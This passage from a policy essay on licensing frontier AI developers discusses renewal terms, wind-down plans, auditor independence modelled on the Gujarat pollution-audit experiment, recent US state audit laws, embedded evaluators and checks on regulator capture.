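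Stepping in makes sense when Tarn has behaved badly but its existing models are reasonably safe. If a model itself is dangerous, somebody has to switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Important customers then need a second supplier already in place. A licence could require developers to tell hospitals and similar customers, before they sign a contract, that a model may be switched off and that they need a second supplier.

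An orderly wind-down would have a date for the last new customer, a later date for the end of service, and rules for guarding or destroying the weights afterwards. A company with no future income has little reason to keep paying for security. American reactor owners have to set aside money for dismantling a plant while the plant is still earning, and Tarn could likewise pay into a protected fund during its term. Tarn would get the balance back after an inspector confirmed that the weights were secure.

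These arrangements can change the renewal decision itself. In the earlier example, renewing Tarn after a clean result from weak tests carried an expected harm of about 11. Refusal cost the public 10 and the regulator 15:

| | Public cost | Replacement cost | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 10 | 15 | 25 | Renew |
| Step-in and wind-down only | 4 | 15 | 19 | Renew |
| Sunset clause on supply only | 10 | 5 | 15 | Renew |
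| Both | 4 | 5 | 9 | Refuse |

The reductions are guesses. In this example, though, neither reform makes refusal worthwhile without the other.

### Choosing the term

A short term keeps the evidence fresh and puts less money at stake in each decision. But it also means that the developer spends more of its time close to a possible end, when it has least reason to invest in safety. With a new model every six months and the earlier figure of $2 billion a year, the choice looks like this:

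| Term | Generations of models | Share of the term in its last year | Value of a five-point higher chance of renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 | 50% | $174 million |
| 5 years | 10 | 20% | $380 million |
| 10 years | 20 | 10% | $614 million |

A ten-year licence looks far too long for this technology. Two years looks too short, because a developer that had to apply for renewal 18 months before expiry would be applying six months after getting its licence.

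A rolling licence would avoid much of this problem. Tarn would get a four-year licence and face a full review after two years. If Tarn passed, the licence would be reset to four years. If it failed, Tarn would keep its remaining two years but be banned from larger training runs. As long as it kept passing, Tarn would always have at least two years left, so it would have reason to keep investing in security. The regulator would also find it easier to refuse an extension, because customers would have two years to move and the step-in plan would rarely be necessary.

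The drawback is that a developer the regulator had judged unfit would keep operating for two years. The regulator would therefore need a separate power to suspend it in an emergency, and should inspect it more often during those two years. Two years is also four generations of models, so new models would still need their own tests whatever the term of the licence. Tarn should be able to reapply within the two years, or it would have little reason to fix what went wrong.

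## Auditing the licensee and the regulator

A panel deciding whether to renew a developer's licence needs evidence it can trust, and some of that evidence will probably come from private auditors. In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who writes harsh reports risks losing customers. The best evidence on how much this matters, and whether a government can fix it, comes from factories in western India.

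### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a pollution audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory picked the auditor and negotiated the price, but the rules set some limits. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

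Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants and ran for two years. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

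- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter got 35,000, and the rest got 40,000.

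The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the engineers repeated readings at some of those plants too, which showed how honest the ordinary audits were. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| | Old system | New system |
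|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit but the engineers' did not, so the clustering did not come from plants honestly aiming for that level to save money. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they told the truth more often, reporting more violations, at the plants where they were paid centrally, were checked, and did not lose business for being truthful. Better auditors volunteering for the new system therefore does not fully explain its results.

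Pollution also fell at plants under the new system. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for plants only slightly over. Honest audits probably wouldn't have reduced pollution much if the regulator had ignored them.

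Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. Two years is also too short to find out whether the colleges would eventually have colluded with the auditors.

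### What would carry over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas frontier AI has a handful of developers and perhaps a handful of organisations that could audit them.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since a levy on developers could fund it. The fee would have to cover realistic testing. If an auditor gets a fixed fee and has to buy its own computing power, it can profit more by giving each model fewer attempts at a task, which makes the model look safer. The regulator should pay for computing power separately or specify the number of attempts.

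Random assignment works less well in a small market because Tarn, the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples, could guess which firms might audit it next and hire them all for other work. Suppose each of five qualified auditors consulted for two of the four developers. If the regulator excluded auditors with such ties, each developer would have an average of 2.5 eligible auditors. Banning auditors from selling developers anything else would prevent these ties, but some firms might then choose consulting over auditing.

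An auditor also needs months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where there is a lot to learn. Three years might suit AI, if Tarn could not dismiss the auditor early. Duflo and colleagues also think that an auditor's reputation protects quality better in a concentrated market, but point out that recent American history gives little reason to rely on reputation.

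The regulator could adapt the repeat checks. With only four audits a year, checking one audit in five would mean checking fewer than one a year, so it would do better to repeat a fifth of the tests in every audit. If an auditor falsified 10 of an audit's 200 tests, repeating 40 at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one falsified result. But if the auditor falsified only the most important test, the chance of catching it would be 20%. The regulator should therefore always repeat the tests that could decide the renewal and choose the other repeats at random.

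Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. Two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but two honest AI testers may disagree about how to get the best performance out of a model. If auditors were paid for matching a second tester's results, they might all adopt the most common method and miss the same dangers. Paying for well-documented discoveries would avoid this but encourage auditors to exaggerate minor flaws.

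### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. In July 2026 the governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It goes beyond the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits start in 2028.

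According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must be independent and experienced and must be given access to all necessary materials. The auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor also cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted report must be published and sent to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

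The right of access and the duty to publish improve on voluntary testing. But the developer still chooses the auditor, as industrial plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The bar on financial interests presumably excludes the audit fee, since otherwise no paid auditor would qualify.

The audit is also limited to checking whether the developer has complied with its own published safety framework. If Tarn's framework promised to test each model for dangerous cyber skills, the auditor could confirm that Tarn had run a test, but would assess the test's quality only if the framework set a standard for it. The audit would therefore be easier to pass if the developer's promises were vague. A licensing authority could correct this by approving the framework before the audit.

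Carahsoft puts the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is only 0.6% of annual revenue. The Gujarat regulator, by contrast, could cut off a plant's electricity. An Illinois audit may still matter despite the small fine, because customers and insurers can read the published version, and a licensing authority could use it when deciding whether to renew a license.

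### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organisations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Companies may pay the organisations that assess them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cyber-security.

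The designated organisations will report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on their methods, governance and funding. The law doesn't require them to publish what they found at any developer. An earlier, more ambitious version included a state commission on AI standards and a definition of audit that included assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed law has no such commission and defines a covered audit as a check on the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

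Developers may want an audit anyway, because SB 813 makes an audit that followed the state's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. Tarn therefore has a reason to buy an audit and, since it can choose among the designated organisations, to look for a lenient auditor.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors of AI systems more generally. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell covered audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not judge its own earlier work for the company, and may not assign anyone who, as the company's employee, had a significant role in the audited matter in the previous 12 months. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would have banned them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor could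 start discussing a job with Tarn as soon as it had finished a favourable report.

The law handles gaps in access better. An auditor has to list anything it couldn't assess and any material gaps in the information or systems it was given. If Tarn withheld the version of its model that has no safeguards, an honest report would show this. But the report goes to Tarn, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to a regulator. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on independence instead of the law's, and their licensing board investigates complaints about them.

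Both laws resemble the old system in Gujarat, which had certificates, rotation and the threat of removal but still produced false reports. California's rules might work better if its auditors fear lawsuits or bad publicity more than Gujarat's did. But California has no programme of repeat tests, so it will rely mostly on complaints to find bad audits. A company that bought a lenient audit is unlikely to complain. The ban on punishing whistleblowers helps, because the auditor's staff may be the only other people who know the audit was lenient.

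Other governments may adopt similar schemes. DLA Piper mentions a Virginia law that requires officials to study one, and a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the auditors that large developers hire. Auditors would then risk losing their licence, as long as officials were willing to revoke it when there were few replacements.

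### The White House Accord and other arrangements

Voluntary arrangements have developed faster than laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. According to NDTV Profit, it is legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". A board committee could protect an auditor from managers who disliked the audit's findings, but the board also works for the company.

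Anthropic's proposed federal law would give testing much larger consequences, since the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. The system would then be more like Gujarat's, where pollution fell because the regulator acted on what it learned. A lenient tester would also become far more valuable to a developer, so it would matter more who chose the testers and whether anybody repeated their work.

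| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Access | Who sees the report? | Who checks the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new system | Random draw | Central pool | Pollution readings on site | Plant and regulator | Independent colleges |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | All necessary materials | State officials, and the public in redacted form | Attorney general enforces the law |
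| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer may pay | No guaranteed right | No duty to publish findings | State agency, which can remove its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Not set by the law | Not set by the law | No guaranteed right, but gaps go in the report | Audited company | State agency or accountancy board |
| White House Accord | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | No legal right | No legal duty to publish | No legal check |
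| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | Presumably Anthropic | Works inside the company | No legal duty to publish | No legal check |
| Australian committee's proposal | Not settled | Not settled | "Employee-like" | Not settled | Not settled |

The American arrangements all let the developer choose its auditor, and that choice gave auditors a reason to lie under the old Gujarat system. Assigning auditors at random would cost little, and Illinois could add random assignment to its existing law before the first audits in 2028.

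### Evaluators who work inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for months and can watch decisions as people make them, whereas an ordinary auditor visits once a year. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, except that they would work for a private organisation and the developer could decide whom to let in.

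An evaluator working alongside the developer's staff might notice that a team had skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, which an annual auditor might never find in the files. But an evaluator whose access depends on the developer's goodwill may hesitate to tell outsiders. The Australian committee's "employee-like access" has the same advantage, and it would be considerably safer if a public institute employed the evaluators and a law protected their access.

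Anthropic has reportedly chosen Accenture, a large consulting company, as an embedded evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's model, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

Choosing Accenture has some advantages. It has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could easily survive without Anthropic's fee, whereas a small non-profit evaluator might not. It also has experience handling clients' secrets and works with Anthropic's competitors. Its evaluators wouldn't necessarily be dishonest, but Accenture has an interest in the success of the joint business, which could be worth much more than the fee, and paying the evaluators centrally wouldn't remove that interest. AB 1405 forbids a registered auditor from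 taking on a company when a business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A partnership of this size seems to fit that rule, though it is unclear whether an embedded evaluation would count as a covered audit.

A licensing authority could accept Accenture's reports as useful information but give them little weight in a renewal decision. It could also ask Anthropic to appoint a second evaluator with no commercial ties, then compare the two evaluators' reports.

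### A public register of what the regulator receives

Better audits of Tarn would not reveal whether the regulator was going easy on it. Outsiders would first need to know what Tarn supplied. A public register could list every resource the regulator gets from a licensee, with its value, its conditions, the date it ends and the time needed to replace it. With the figures from the earlier examples, part of the entry for Tarn might look like this:

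| Resource | Value | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Donated computing power | $20 million a year | 18 months |
| Ten seconded specialists | $4 million a year | 12 months |
| AI tools for 40 office tasks | $1 for the first year | 3 months |
| Access to Tarn's unreleased models | No market price | Impossible without Tarn |

The 12-month figure is a guess. As the table shows, a register that listed only dollar values would be misleading, because the office tools cost almost nothing but would take months of staff time to replace.

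Tarn should have to file its own list of what it gave, so that an auditor could compare it with the register. A mismatch might come from a clerical error or an unrecorded favour. The register should also include job offers to officials and the dates of any pending decisions, because a gift made three months before a licence renewal deserves more attention than one made three years before. Some entries would need redaction for security, but the published register could still include the totals.

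The register would help most if it triggered action, such as requiring the regulator to publish a replacement plan whenever one developer supplied more than a quarter of its computing power. Disclosure alone would not end the dependence, and Tarn might even welcome being listed as a generous supporter of AI safety.

An auditor could also test officials' estimates of the replacement times, which may be too optimistic. The simplest test would be for the regulator to stop using Tarn's computers and software for a week and record which work stopped. If the regulator couldn't get through the week, it would find this out well before Tarn's licence expired.

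### Inspectors general and legislative auditors

American federal agencies have inspectors general, internal watchdogs who can demand documents and interview staff. They have produced much of the evidence on regulators in other industries, including the review of how the FAA oversaw Boeing. But most of those reports came after a crash, a bank failure or a scandal. An inspector general for an AI regulator would be more useful if it carried out checks on a schedule. If Tarn was supposed to stop supplying the regulator 18 months before its licence expired, the inspector could check that month whether it had, and publish the finding before the panel decided on renewal.

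Inspectors general also depend on the government of the day. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. A White House that favoured Tarn could remove an inspector who asked why the regulator also favoured it. An auditor that answers to the legislature is safer from this pressure. The head of GAO serves a 15-year term and reports to Congress, and Britain's National Audit Office reports to Parliament.

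Either kind of auditor would need its own AI specialists to judge technical decisions. Without them, it could confirm that the regulator had followed its procedures but not that a test was any good. It could borrow specialists from universities or a foreign institute, but not from the regulator it was auditing or from a licensee.

### Repeating tests at a second institute

A second institute could check the regulator's work, as the engineering colleges checked the work of Gujarat's auditors. AISI and CAISI might each repeat a random sample of the other's tests, with neither knowing in advance which of its tests would be repeated. The two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, but joint testing is less useful for this purpose because each institute sees the other's results before it commits to its own.

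Rotating state and federal bank examiners revealed differences in their strictness because both groups used the same rating scale. Two AI institutes would also need a common scale for rotation to reveal such differences.

The domestic and foreign institutes would also need independent access to Tarn's model. If Tarn gave both the same weakened version, their results would agree but be wrong. A government can also delay a foreign institute's access, as the White House reportedly sought to do with AISI, and so prevent it from checking the domestic institute's work in time. A university laboratory in the same country might be more reliable if it had a legal right to the model and funding from the legislature.

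Some disagreement would be innocent. Suppose a model can break into a test network one time in three. If each institute gives it a single attempt, one will see a success and the other a failure about 44% of the time, even if both are perfectly honest:

2 × 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.44.

If two institutes each made 30 attempts at a task, their success rates would differ by more than 24 percentage points by chance only about one time in 20, so a larger gap would deserve an explanation. At $300 per attempt, each institute would spend $9,000 per task, which is affordable for a few crucial tasks but not for hundreds.

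### Comparing suppliers with other developers

The most direct test for favouritism is to compare how a regulator treats developers that supply it with how it treats those that don't. This would also provide the baseline needed to judge an accusation of capture. But there may be too few licence renewals to conclude much. Suppose two of four developers supply the regulator, and it renews both of their licences and refuses the other two. A regulator that chose two developers at random would produce the same result one time in six.

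Smaller decisions are more numerous. Suppose the regulator handled 40 late incident reports, half from suppliers and half from others:

| | Penalised | Not penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 5 | 15 |
| Other developers | 12 | 8 |

If supplying the regulator made no difference, a gap this large in the suppliers' favour would appear only about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the 20 supplier reports come from two companies, and one of them might have had good excuses. Suppliers may also be better run and able to afford both a safety team and a gift to the regulator.

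An auditor could address some of this by following the same developer over time. If the regulator penalised most of Tarn's late reports before Tarn lent it computers, stopped during the loan, and resumed when it ended, differences between companies could not explain the pattern. Tarn's conduct might still have changed, so outside reviewers could read old files with the names removed and say what penalty they would have chosen. With four developers, a knowledgeable reviewer would often guess whose file it was, but the exercise should still reveal large differences in treatment.

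These audits can work only if the regulator records its reasons, including its reasons for not acting, because quietly dropping an investigation leaves much less to audit than refusing a licence.

### The limits of AI measurement

Duflo and her colleagues could catch false reports because the law limited particles in chimney smoke to 150 milligrams per cubic metre and the engineers knew how to measure them. No comparable unit exists for how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon or to escape its developer's control. AB 1405 allows for this gap by requiring auditors to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

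Even an honest audit can't certify that a frontier model is safe. The auditor may elicit less from the model than a determined criminal would, and a clean result is weak evidence about dangers that nobody has written a test for. Paying auditors centrally would remove a reason to lie, but it wouldn't help anyone work out what to measure. If regulators and developers treated an audit as proof of safety, it could do harm by making a weak test look authoritative.

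Auditors can check many things without measuring how dangerous a model is. They can check whether Tarn released the same model the testers saw, whether it reported incidents on time and ran the tests it had promised, and who had access to the weights. A failure on these points would be a respectable reason to refuse to renew Tarn's license, even if nobody could say how dangerous its latest model was. Auditors can also check the regulator without settling any scientific question, for example by finding out who supplied its computers.

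The Gujarat data also suggest a check that doesn't require agreement on how to measure danger. Developers often promise stronger safeguards once a model's test scores pass a threshold. If a developer's scores repeatedly landed just below its own threshold, the regulator should repeat those tests first. With only a few models a year, this pattern could easily arise by chance, but repeating the tests would help show whether it had.
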